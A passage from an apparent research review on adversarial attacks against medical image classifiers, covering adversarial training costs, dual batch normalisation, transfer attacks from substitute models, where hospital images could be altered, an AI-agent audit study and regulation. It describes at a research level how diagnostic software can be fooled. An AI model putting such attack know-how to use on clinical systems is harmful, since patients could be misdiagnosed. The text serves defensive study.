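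*Exploring Adversarial Watermarking in Transformer-Based Models* (2025) reports that PGD sharply lowered the accuracy of a vision transformer that classifies skin diseases, and that adversarial training restored it. The paper concludes that such models can be safe for medical use if properly protected, but its experiment used only PGD, for both training and testing. PGD is a much better test than FGSM, but Neethunath and colleagues' ResNet-50 kept 66% accuracy under PGD and only 28% under their AutoAttack test, so a claim of clinical safety needs tests with more than one attack.

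## What adversarial training costs on unaltered images

Adversarial training usually makes a classifier somewhat worse on unaltered images. On Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues' kidney slides, clean AUC fell only slightly, from 0.960 to 0.954. On Dong, Chen and colleagues' two-class retinal task, PGD training cut clean accuracy from 71.3% to 58.8%. Most hospital images are unaltered, so the lower performance affects nearly every patient, while the protection matters only for the few whose images someone attacks.

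### Why resisting attacks can lower accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple task in which adversarial training unavoidably reduces accuracy on unaltered data. In medical terms, each patient has one strong sign, +1 for illness and −1 for health, which is right 95% of the time. Each patient also has many weak signs, each a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean slightly above zero (+η) in ill patients and slightly below zero (−η) in healthy ones.

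With 10,000 weak signs and η = 0.03, each weak sign alone gives the right diagnosis only 51.2% of the time, but their average is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker with a budget of 2η = 0.06 can lower every weak sign of an ill patient by 0.06, which moves the average from about +0.03 to about −0.03, while the strong sign barely changes.

| Classifier relies on | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Clean AUC |
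|---|---|---|---|
| The 10,000 weak signs | 99.9% | 0.1% | 1.00 |
| The strong sign | 95% | 95% | 0.95 |

The strong sign alone gives 95% accuracy, and no classifier can exceed that on unaltered images without falling below 95% under attack. The attack gives an ill patient the weak signs of a healthy person. An attacked ill patient with a correct strong sign therefore looks the same as an unattacked healthy person with a misleading one. The classifier must give both the same diagnosis, so it gets one of them wrong. Correct strong signs are 19 times as common as misleading ones, so accuracy under attack can be at most 19 times the error rate on unaltered images. A classifier with 99% accuracy on unaltered images keeps at most 19% under attack, and one with 96% keeps at most 76%. More training data cannot raise these limits, because they come from the signs themselves.

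The proof shows that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but not that they do in medical images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar task in which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, although ordinary training finds a fragile one. The paper calls a pattern a useful nonrobust feature if it predicts the label on ordinary images but a small perturbation can make it point to the wrong label. Adversarial training discourages a network from using such patterns, and the loss of performance on unaltered images depends on how much diagnostic information they carry.

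It may be possible to remove some vulnerability without reducing accuracy on unaltered images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks on nonrobust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one network's weights. Removing only those blind spots would not remove any useful information from the network.

### Fragile patterns in medical images

In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues measured how much diagnostic information the fragile patterns carry in five MedMNIST collections. They borrowed the experiment from Ilyas and colleagues:

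1. Train a classifier normally.
2. Take each training image that it classifies correctly, pick a diagnosis at random, and perturb the image until the classifier gives that diagnosis. Mouton and colleagues used 100 steps of PGD at ε = 4/255.
3. Label the perturbed image with the random diagnosis.
4. Train a new classifier on these images alone, and test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

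To a radiologist, the new training images would look unchanged but mislabelled. Only the fragile patterns match the labels, so a classifier that does better than guessing in the last step must have learned from them. In Ilyas and colleagues' version, a classifier trained this way reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%.

The medical classifiers did better than guessing on all five collections. Their balanced accuracy was 59.24% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. Conventionally trained networks can therefore base much of a diagnosis on patterns that no doctor could check.

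Mouton and colleagues then trained robust networks with the TRADES loss (ε = 4/255, β = 5) and tested them with AutoAttack at the same ε. The last column below is an adversarial success rate that weights all classes equally, calculated as one minus the ratio of the two accuracies.

| Images | Balanced accuracy, no attack | Under AutoAttack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides (PathMNIST) | 76.08% | 57.45% | 24.5% |
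| Chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST) | 83.68% | 73.85% | 11.7% |
| Retinal OCT (OctMNIST) | 72.60% | 59.00% | 18.7% |
| Abdominal CT (OrganSMNIST) | 73.71% | 67.88% | 7.9% |
| Breast ultrasound (BreastMNIST) | 74.75% | 64.79% | 13.3% |

The conventional networks had almost no correct answers left under attack. On ordinary images, though, they were better than the robust networks on every collection, by 2 to 12 points. The team also tested both kinds of network on MedMNIST-C, which alters the test images with noise, blur, contrast changes, JPEG compression and similar faults. These are the results for the two collections with large losses:

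| Images | Training | Ordinary images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | Conventional | 88.55% | 24.89% |
| Tissue slides | Adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% |
| Retinal OCT | Conventional | 82.90% | 27.72% |
| Retinal OCT | Adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% |

On corrupted OCT scans, the conventional network was barely better than guessing among four classes. The robust networks did better than the conventional ones on corrupted images in four of the five collections. The exception was the chest X-rays, where the classifier trained only on fragile patterns came within about two points of the robust network on ordinary images.

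For tissue slides, the robust network loses 12.5 points on ordinary images and gains 20.9 on corrupted ones, so it performs better overall if more than 37% of a hospital's images are that badly corrupted. For OCT scans, the break-even share is 24%. If the only threat were an attack as strong as AutoAttack, the break-even shares would be about 18% for tissue slides and 15% for OCT scans. Few hospitals would expect so many attacks, so the case for the robust network depends on how much worse a deliberately caused error is than an ordinary one.

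Macro-averaged AUC followed the same trends in Mouton and colleagues' experiment, so the robust networks must also be worse at ranking patients, and changing the decision threshold would not recover the loss.

The loss of 2 to 12 points applies to one setting. A smaller β in the TRADES loss would probably have reduced accuracy less and given less protection, as it did on CIFAR-10. Raising ε to 8/255 lowered clean accuracy slightly further. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the loss, since the team tried between 12 and 32 configurations of each robust network. But all the images were only 32 × 32 pixels and the networks had no pretraining, and both choices could affect the size of the loss.

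### More data and a second set of normalisation layers

In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues reached the more hopeful conclusion that, with enough data and a change to the network, adversarial training does not reduce performance on unaltered images. They trained ResNet-50 networks against 10 steps of PGD at ε = 0.005 on a 0 to 1 scale, about 1.3 grey levels. The images were 3,081 slices from knee MRI scans, 6,691 patches from lung CT scans and 191,027 chest X-rays from CheXpert.

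Ordinary adversarial training clearly lowered AUC on the MRI and CT images and lowered it less on the X-rays. The three tasks differ in much more than the number of images, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the amount of data. The team isolated it in a second experiment by training on 1% of the X-rays (1,910), 10% (19,103) and all of them. For an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and pneumothorax, ordinary adversarial training gave about the same AUC with all the X-rays as with a tenth of them, so more data alone did not remove the loss in AUC.

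Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved accuracy on unaltered images when there were few training images, most clearly on handwritten digits, because the attacked images served as extra training data. As the training set grew, the adversarially trained networks became less accurate on unaltered images than conventional ones.

Han and colleagues' change to the network was dual batch normalisation. A batch normalisation layer takes the values that one filter produces across a batch, subtracts their mean μ, divides by their standard deviation σ, multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned offset β:

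new value = γ · (value − μ) / σ + β

This β is unrelated to the one in the TRADES loss. In dual batch normalisation, every such layer exists twice, once for clean images and once for attacked ones, while the filters are shared. One training update works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of 64 clean images.
2. Compute an attacked copy of each image with PGD.
3. Pass the clean images through the network with the clean normalisation layers, and compute their loss.
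4. Pass the attacked images through the same filters with the adversarial normalisation layers, and compute their loss.
5. Add the two losses and update the network. Both losses change the filters, but each changes only its own normalisation layers.

Han and colleagues argue that a single set of batch normalisation layers smooths the loss surface so much that the network misses details that separate the classes. With two sets, the layers for unaltered images keep those details. The network with dual batch normalisation had an AUC close to the conventional network's on all three kinds of image, and its AUC kept rising as the team added X-rays.

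Pneumonia was the exception, because the adversarially trained networks were less accurate and less stable on it than the conventional one. The team suggests that the network saw too few cases, since only 2.4% of CheXpert images are positive for pneumonia. But they also treated uncertain labels as positive in training, and their preprint lists 20,656 pneumonia labels among 224,316 X-rays, or 9.2%. If that count includes the uncertain labels, about three quarters of the labels treated as positive were doubtful, and unreliable labels may explain the result as well as scarcity does.

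### The network needs to know which images are attacked

A network with two sets of normalisation layers can use only one set for a given image. *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this choice matters for ResNet-18 trained on clean and attacked CIFAR-10 photographs, with ε = 8/255.

| Normalisation layers | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
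|---|---|---|---|
| One set for all images | 88.06% | 49.75% | 7.03% |
| Two sets, tested with the adversarial set | 82.77% | 51.33% | 46.19% |
| Two sets, tested with the clean set | 94.91% | 0.32% | 0.10% |
| Separate μ and σ, shared γ and β, tested with the clean μ and σ | 89.22% | 49.48% | 42.95% |

The network is accurate but has no resistance to attack with the clean layers, while the adversarial layers make it resistant but lower its clean accuracy by 12 points. Reporting the first set's clean accuracy alongside the second set's robust accuracy would describe a classifier that doesn't exist. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) points out that nobody knows at test time whether an image is clean or attacked. A hospital could add a detector to choose the layers, but an attacker would then only have to fool the detector.

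This probably explains much of the difference between the two medical experiments. Han and colleagues credit the clean layers with preserving accuracy and the adversarial layers with providing robustness, so their unchanged clean AUC most likely comes from an unprotected network. Another result in the preprint fits this reading: with dual batch normalisation, raising the training ε from 0.005 to 0.04 caused no significant loss of performance. An eightfold stronger attack should reduce performance if the layers under test had to resist it.

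It is fairer to compare Mouton and colleagues' robust networks with Han and colleagues' adversarially trained network that has one set of layers. In both experiments, these networks did worse on ordinary images. The size of the loss may also depend on the perturbation budget, which was three times as large in Mouton and colleagues' training, and on resolution, since Han and colleagues' X-rays were 256 × 256 pixels. Neither team varied resolution alone.

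On pathology slides, Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues measured a clean AUC of 0.946 with dual batch normalisation, compared with 0.954 for ordinary adversarial training. Dual batch normalisation added no robustness.

Other changes to normalisation may reduce the loss of clean accuracy without requiring a choice at test time. Compared with the adversarial layers, the network in the last row of the table was 3 points less accurate under AutoAttack but 6 points more accurate on clean images. However, the same design had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack when trained and tested at ε = 16/255. In *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, Wang et al. removed the layers entirely. On ImageNet, adversarial training then lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 2.00 points instead of 16.78, and accuracy under PGD rose from 13.57% to 23.56%. Much of that network's loss of clean accuracy therefore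 came from batch normalisation and was not necessary for robustness. A similar test on medical images could show whether the absence of batch normalisation also explains ConvNeXt's success in Neethunath and colleagues' skin-cancer experiment.

### "No significant difference" is not equality

Han and colleagues conclude that their networks with dual batch normalisation match conventional ones because they found no significant difference in AUC. The preprint gives the figures:

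| Task | Conventional AUC | Adversarial, dual normalisation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung CT, malignancy | 0.952 | 0.955 | 0.472 |
| Knee MRI, complete ligament tear | 0.921 | 0.918 | 0.499 |
| X-ray, enlarged heart | 0.798 | 0.853 | 0.177 |
| X-ray, pneumonia | 0.857 | 0.794 | 0.350 |
| X-ray, pneumothorax | 0.865 | 0.791 | 0.330 |

Averaged over the seven chest conditions in the preprint, AUC was 0.871 for the conventional network and 0.864 for the adversarially trained one. The losses were larger for pneumonia (0.063) and pneumothorax (0.074), though the preprint counts neither as a significant difference.

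A high p-value means that chance could easily produce a difference this large if the networks were equally good, but they may still differ, because a small test often can't detect a real difference. The CheXpert test set had only 202 X-rays. The conventional network's published sensitivity and specificity for pneumothorax, 0.714 and 0.795, match 5 of 7 patients with pneumothorax and 155 of 195 without it, so the AUC for this condition probably depends on only seven positive cases.

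With seven cases, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a 95% interval of about ±0.17 around an AUC of 0.865. The preprint reports an interval of 0.836 to 0.895, which is about a sixth as wide and too narrow for so few patients. The team also required p < 0.001 for significance. At that threshold, if the two networks' AUC estimates are correlated at 0.5, the AUC for pneumothorax would have had to fall by about 0.30 to count as significantly worse.

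A non-inferiority test requires evidence that the new network's AUC is not unacceptably lower. Before the test, doctors choose a margin, the largest loss of AUC they would accept in exchange for robustness. The new network passes only if the entire 95% interval for the difference in AUC lies above the negative of that margin. For pneumothorax, with the same correlation, the interval runs from about −0.26 to +0.12. With a margin of 0.05 the network fails, because the data are compatible with a loss about five times as large.

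Showing non-inferiority at this margin would take a much larger test. If both networks truly had an AUC of 0.865, the test would need about 170 patients with pneumothorax, or roughly 5,000 X-rays at the same prevalence, to have an 80% chance of success. The pathology result has the same weakness. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues call an AUC of 0.946 "not significantly inferior" to 0.960 because p = 0.58, but their test did not set a margin.

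### Images from other hospitals and scanners

Han and colleagues also tested their CheXpert networks, without further training, on 22,433 X-rays from 6,187 patients in another collection, ChestX-ray8. The network with dual batch normalisation did better than the one with ordinary adversarial training and about as well as the conventional one overall. But it was slightly worse than the conventional network for an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung). On the much smaller set of 202 internal X-rays, it had been better than the conventional network by 0.055 for an enlarged heart.

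Mouton and colleagues' robust networks coped better with artificial noise and blur, but Han and colleagues' robust network had no advantage on images from a different hospital. Results on artificially corrupted images are therefore a limited guide to performance at a new hospital. Han and colleagues attribute their result to a shift in pixel intensities between the two collections and to the greater amount of data that robust training needs.

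Contrast is one such difference between scanners. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training left their X-ray classifier sensitive to higher contrast, as conventional training did. Their method, RTDA, combines adversarial training with altered images and was the only one that handled both the contrast change and the attacks well on X-rays.

RTDA lowered clean accuracy little or not at all on X-rays and mammograms, but it did lower it on lung ultrasound, as ordinary adversarial training did. The ultrasound images were 3,119 frames from only 195 videos, and frames from one video look much alike. The training set therefore held far less information than the number of images suggests, which may be why accuracy fell even though the training budget was smaller than for X-rays.

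### Confidence and calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the patients it gives an 80% probability of illness are ill. Doctors who act on the probability need good calibration as well as a good AUC. Researchers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

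On photographs, adversarial training has improved calibration in some tests and worsened it in others. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) found that it substantially improved calibration on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, reproduced an earlier finding of improved calibration on a small group of networks, where the average calibration error was 0.088 for robust networks and 0.272 for conventional ones. Across a broad set of networks, however, it found that adversarial training made calibration worse.

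For medical images, Martínez-Martínez and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for ill, 0 for healthy), so lower is better. RTDA scored low on X-rays with both normal and raised contrast. On mammograms with normal contrast, it beat the other methods designed for contrast changes. On high-contrast mammograms, the only method that beat it was training on altered contrast alone. The Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking, so a good score doesn't show which of the two improved.

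A hospital can often repair poor calibration after training by dividing the network's scores by a constant chosen on a separate set of patients. In a two-class task, this does not change the order of patients, so the AUC stays the same, but it does not protect the probabilities from an attacker. *CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2026) calculates an upper limit on how badly a perturbation of a given length can distort a classifier's calibration, and tests the method on 11 medical classification tasks. The method works on networks that are already trained, so a developer could use it to compare a conventional network with an adversarially trained one.

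### Who bears the cost

An average loss of one or two points can hide a large loss for one disease or one group of patients. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) found that adversarial training can cause serious disparities between classes in both clean and robust accuracy. Han and colleagues' results for pneumonia and pneumothorax would fit that pattern, but seven patients are too few to establish it.

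*CheXclusion* (2020) found that the sensitivity of conventionally trained chest X-ray classifiers differed by patients' sex, age, race and type of insurance. Most of the gaps had no significant correlation with a group's share of the patients who had the disease, so collecting more images from smaller groups may not close them. Adversarial training could widen or narrow these gaps, depending on whether the patterns it suppresses matter more for some patients than for others.

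*Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) resamples the test set so that every group has the same size and the same share of ill patients, then subtracts the overall AUC from each group's AUC. Neither of these X-ray studies included adversarially trained networks. Running this calculation on a conventional network and an adversarially trained one, with and without an attack, would show whether the groups whose AUC falls on unaltered images are the same ones whose AUC improves under attack.

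### What radiologists see in the saliency maps

Adversarial training may also have a benefit on unaltered images. A saliency map colours each pixel by how strongly it affects the network's loss, using the same gradient as FGSM. Han and colleagues asked six radiologists to rate how well these maps pointed to the disease, on 100 images of each kind. A score of 0 meant no connection with the disease, 3 a definite but partial connection, and 5 a clear and unambiguous one.

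| Images | Conventional training | Adversarial training | Adversarial, dual normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

Dual normalisation made the largest difference on MRI, where ordinary adversarial training barely improved the maps. Even the best overall average stayed below 3. The radiologists also disagreed, with one averaging 2.12 and another 3.30 for the X-ray maps of the network with dual normalisation.

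Training on altered images does not by itself explain the improvement. In a smaller check, one radiologist rated X-ray maps from networks trained in three ways, and the average rating was 1.14 for weak random noise, 1.35 for strong random noise and 2.14 for adversarial perturbations.

Mouton and colleagues' experiment suggests that a conventional network's map may look like noise because the network relies on patterns that people can't see. Smoothing the map to make it look sensible would hide how the network works, whereas adversarial training changes the patterns the network uses. Han and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether clearer maps help doctors make better diagnoses, because the radiologists rated the maps and did not use them to diagnose patients.

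## Evidence closer to clinical use: transfer attacks, human observers and audits

A white-box attack requires the classifier's parameters. Someone inside the company that built the software might have them, but a clinic trying to deceive an insurer's software usually would not, and would have to rely on a transfer attack from a substitute model. The success rate of a thorough white-box attack is therefore an upper limit on the clinic's success rate at a given ε. The gap between the two depends mostly on how closely the substitute resembles the target.

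### Attacks built on substitute models

Bortsova and colleagues measured this shortfall in 2021 on three tasks. They used 88,702 retinal photographs to detect diabetic retinopathy serious enough for referral, 112,120 chest X-rays to recognise 14 conditions, and 327,680 patches of lymph-node tissue to detect the spread of breast cancer. They assumed an attacker who could alter an image before it reached the classifier, but who didn't have the classifier's parameters and couldn't submit trial images. They trained two architectures, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, and split each training set in half by patient so that the target and the substitute could be trained on different people.

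They attacked with FGSM and 20-step PGD at ε = 0.02 on a −1 to 1 scale, about 2.6 grey levels. They tried six values of ε from 0.01 to 0.06 and chose the largest at which the change still looked subtle. The table gives the target's AUC, averaged over both attacks and both architectures, when the target and substitute were trained on the same images. "Pretrained" networks started from ImageNet weights and "random" ones from random weights.

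| Architectures | Target | Substitute | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | Pretrained | – | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| No attack | Random | – | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same | Pretrained | Pretrained | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Same | Random | Random | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same | Random | Pretrained | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Same | Pretrained | Random | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
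| Different | Pretrained | Pretrained | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Different | Random | Random | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different | Random | Pretrained | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Different | Pretrained | Random | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

Keeping a pretrained retinal network's parameters secret gave no protection when the attacker used a pretrained substitute of the same architecture. AUC fell to 0.00, as low as in Finlayson and colleagues' white-box attack on the same kind of task. Against the same targets, a randomly initialised substitute of the other architecture was much less effective, lowering AUC only from 0.94 to 0.86.

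Bortsova and colleagues suggest that pretrained networks resemble one another because they keep features learned from ImageNet. Identical starting weights can't fully explain the resemblance, because attacks on retinal and X-ray classifiers also transferred better between pretrained networks of different architectures. Pretraining increased transfer most for retinal photographs, where it also improved clean AUC the most, and reduced transfer on lymph-node tissue, where it didn't improve AUC. Three tasks are too few to establish that gains in transfer follow gains in AUC.

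Attacks were also weaker when the attacker's network and the target were trained on separate data. In the next table, every network started from random weights, and the target was always trained on the first half of the data.

| Architectures | Substitute's training data | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same half as the target | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same | The other half | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
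| Same | Half of the other half | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Different | Same half as the target | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different | The other half | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Different | Half of the other half | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

Bortsova and colleagues write that separate training data helped both architectures against both attacks, but their supplement contains an exception. When one DenseNet-121 was used to attack another on retinal photographs, the AUC under FGSM was 0.45 whether or not the two models shared training images. Under PGD it was 0.53 with shared images and 0.51 without.

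The two halves also came from the same collection, so they had the same mix of scanners and patients. An attacker with images from another hospital might do worse. But an attacker could also train several substitutes and look for a perturbation that fools all of them, which the team did not try.

A classifier that a hospital trains on a small private dataset is still vulnerable to transfer attacks if it starts from a public pretrained network. Bortsova and colleagues trained target classifiers on 3,906 retinal photographs, a tenth of one half of their data, and attacked them using substitutes trained on all of the other half. The pretrained classifiers' AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.13 when the substitute had the same architecture and to 0.45 when it had a different one. The AUC of the randomly initialised classifiers barely changed, from 0.61 to 0.60, but a classifier with an AUC of 0.61 is of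 little clinical use.

FGSM usually transferred better than PGD, although PGD was stronger in white-box tests. The supplement lists 48 pairings of networks with shared training data, and FGSM lowered AUC more than PGD did in at least 36 of them. In every pairing where PGD lowered AUC more, the two networks had the same architecture or were both pretrained on ImageNet. PGD's repeated steps probably fit the perturbation to details of the substitute that a dissimilar target lacks. FGSM also moves every pixel by the full budget, so its perturbation is larger overall. A transfer test should therefore include both attacks.

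Bortsova and colleagues conclude that medical classifiers may not be very easy to attack without access to their parameters, because the perturbations became visible before they did the most damage. That conclusion comes from the randomly initialised networks on which they tuned ε. It doesn't fit their pretrained retinal networks, which failed completely even when the perturbations were subtle.

An attacker who can submit trial images and read the classifier's scores can use Square Attack, which needs no substitute model. Against Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues' conventionally trained ResNet-50, it flipped the predictions for 24.0% of tissue tiles at ε = 0.0015, compared with 50.2% for white-box PGD. Against their vision transformer, it flipped 3.1%, compared with 14.4% for PGD. On the ResNet, Square Attack took about 32 seconds per tile and FGSM less than a tenth of a second, but the longer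 time is no obstacle to someone who wants to alter one patient's slide. A supplier could make the attack harder by limiting how many images each user may submit, or by showing the diagnosis without its score.

### What a human observer can see

To find when adversarial noise becomes visible, Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues attacked three tissue tiles with PGD at 50 strengths between 0 and 0.5. A doctor who did not know the strengths marked each resulting tile as having detectable noise or not. Logistic regression on the answers gave a detection threshold of ε = 0.19 for noise computed on the ResNet and 0.13 for noise computed on the transformer. On a 0 to 1 pixel scale, those are about 48 and 33 grey levels, roughly 90 to 130 times the largest of the team's three main budgets. The transformer's noise followed the edges of the patches into which the network divides an image, and this regular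 pattern may be why the doctor noticed it at a lower strength.

A test with one doctor and three tiles is weak evidence for a general threshold. Bortsova and colleagues, comparing altered and original X-rays side by side, could see a faint change at about 2.6 grey levels. They found the noise easier to see on X-rays than on retinal photographs, although the same FGSM budget altered the photographs more as measured by structural similarity, the usual numerical measure. Noise is easier to see on a smooth X-ray than on stained tissue, and readers notice more when they have the original for comparison. FGSM noise would probably be easier to spot than the PGD noise in the doctor's test, since FGSM images had lower structural similarity than PGD images on all three of Bortsova and colleagues' tasks.

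The visibility of a perturbation matters only if a person looks at the image. Suppose software sorts a hospital's X-rays and doctors read only those it marks as suspicious. An attack that makes an ill patient look healthy to the software keeps the X-ray from reaching a doctor, so even obvious noise could go unnoticed. The same could happen at an insurer that approves claims automatically.

If a doctor reads every image before seeing the software's answer, the attack does much less harm, because a faint perturbation leaves the signs of disease as easy to recognise as before. Many clinics fall between these cases, with the doctor seeing the image and the software's answer together. The outcome then depends on how readily the doctor overrules the software, which neither team measured.

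A program may easily detect a perturbation that people can't see, as Ma and colleagues' detector showed. Heat maps of the image regions behind a classifier's decision are a less reliable way to spot an attack. In Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues' experiment, attacks spread the ResNet's highlighted region into irrelevant tissue but did not visibly change the transformer's map.

### Between the scanner and the classifier

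A hospital image passes through several systems, and someone could alter it in any of them. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) lists the scanner, the picture archive, long-term storage and the radiologist's workstation among the points where data are at risk. A 2019 white paper, *10 Steps to Strategically Build and Implement your Enterprise Imaging System*, warns that an intruder could falsify content in an imaging device, the archive or the patient's record.

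Bortsova and colleagues point to serious security gaps in DICOM, the standard format and protocol for medical images, which was designed before cybersecurity was a concern. They also cite an investigation that found more than 45 million medical images on over 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries, all accessible without hacking tools. Such a large supply of real images would help an attacker train a substitute model, although being able to read images does not mean being able to change them.

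Most experiments add the perturbation to the image data just before it enters the network. An attacker with that much access could simply overwrite the diagnosis. Perturbations make more sense for someone who legitimately supplies the image but doesn't control the software, such as a clinic that sends images to an insurer. That attacker has to change the image file, and the perturbation must still work after rounding to 8 bits, windowing and resizing. A laboratory success rate overstates the danger from such a clinic unless the researchers tested saved files.

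The digital fingerprint that Finlayson and colleagues proposed would not help if the clinic could alter the image before the scanner made the fingerprint.

### Incidents in hospitals

Finlayson, Ma, Bortsova, Ghaffari Laleh and their colleagues all attacked classifiers they had trained themselves. Their results show what is possible, but they are not evidence that anyone has used a perturbation against a diagnostic classifier in clinical use.

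Records of ordinary cyberattacks on hospitals also don't show whether anyone has tried an adversarial perturbation. Healthcare in Europe quotes Po-Hao Chen, chair of the security committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM), as saying that "no published data exists on successful attacks against hospital radiology departments specifically". He was speaking of cyberattacks in general, which he believes have increased exponentially since 2000. The same article cites FBI figures of 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches at American healthcare organisations in 2025. These crimes lock or steal data and are hard to miss, but a successful perturbation would look like an ordinary misdiagnosis unless the hospital had the original file to compare. A lack of reports would therefore be weak evidence that nobody has tried it.

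Without knowing how often attacks happen, a hospital can't judge whether they are common enough to justify what adversarial training costs on ordinary images.

### AI agents as security auditors

*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (July 2026) addresses the problem that few hospitals have the staff to test a classifier's security. In the study, AI agents receive a trained model, patient data and a written procedure, and must write the code and produce a score.

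The models work on tables of numbers, not on images. One dataset has 30 measurements of cells from breast biopsies, and the other has eight values, such as heart rate and age, for predicting death in intensive care. The score is

security score = 100 × (0.35F + 0.25M + 0.20C + 0.20B)

F = max(0, 1 − (clean AUC − AUC under FGSM))

Here M measures how hard it is to tell from the model who was in its training data, C measures the model's calibration, and B counts the steps needed to move a patient's data across the decision boundary. To compute F, the agent fits a logistic regression to 30% of the training data, takes the gradient from that substitute model, and measures the target model's AUC on 100 test patients. F is the AUC lost under this transfer attack, not a success rate.

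| Data | Model | F | Security score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast biopsies | Logistic regression | 0.004 | 56.84 |
| Breast biopsies | Random forest, recalibrated | 0.521 | 71.21 |
| Breast biopsies | XGBoost, adversarially trained | 1.000 | 90.41 |
| Intensive care | Logistic regression | 0.767 | 55.60 |
| Intensive care | Random forest, recalibrated | 0.324 | 59.60 |
| Intensive care | XGBoost, adversarially trained | 1.000 | 77.71 |

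The paper says a model whose AUC falls from 1.0 to 0.5 scores near 0, but its formula gives 0.5. An F near 0 requires an almost complete reversal of the ranking, as happened with the logistic regression on breast biopsies. A model that ranks patients at random before and after the attack would get a perfect F of 1.

The two perfect scores for XGBoost, a model made of many decision trees, are also ambiguous. Trees have no useful gradient, so the perturbation depends entirely on the substitute model, a logistic regression. The paper acknowledges that its test can't show whether adversarial training worked or the substitute never found a harmful direction. The scoring framework rates a model fit for production at 80 points or more, and the XGBoost model for breast biopsies would fall below 80 if a better attack lowered its AUC by 0.30.

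The audit changes each raw breast measurement by up to the same ε, 0.15, although the measurements have very different scales. A change of 0.15 is trivial for the area of a cell nucleus but larger than the whole range of average smoothness. An image audit would avoid this problem because pixels share one scale.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each matched the reference scores in all 18 of their runs, and GPT-4o did so in 11 of 18. All 54 runs cost about $47. The agents had pseudocode for every attack, so the experiment shows that they can carry out a specified audit cheaply. It did not test whether they would notice that an attack was too weak. Failing to notice this is the mistake that has most often made medical classifiers look safe.

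### What regulators and professional bodies ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration addresses the security of medical software mainly through the manufacturer's application. Its *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on 3 February, applies to any device with software, whether or not it connects to a network. It recommends threat modelling, risk assessment, security testing and documentation of all three.

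FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) deals with AI directly, but in July 2026 it was still a draft marked "Not for implementation". According to a law firm's summary, Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations*, the draft lists seven AI risks that makers of "cyber devices" should address. One is model evasion, which covers FGSM and similar attacks. The final version is on FDA's B-list, the lower of its two priority lists. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal 2027.

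FDA reviewers are already asking security questions about AI devices, before the final text is published. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* describes a "dramatic increase" in these questions, even for products that never connect to the internet. The law firm's examples concern data poisoning and access to personal data, not altered images. Neither FDA document can impose a maximum adversarial success rate, because FDA guidance is not legally binding.

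Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and lists adversarial examples among the threats to address. It sets no numerical limit. As adopted, the Act would apply this requirement from August 2027 to AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to August 2028 at the latest.

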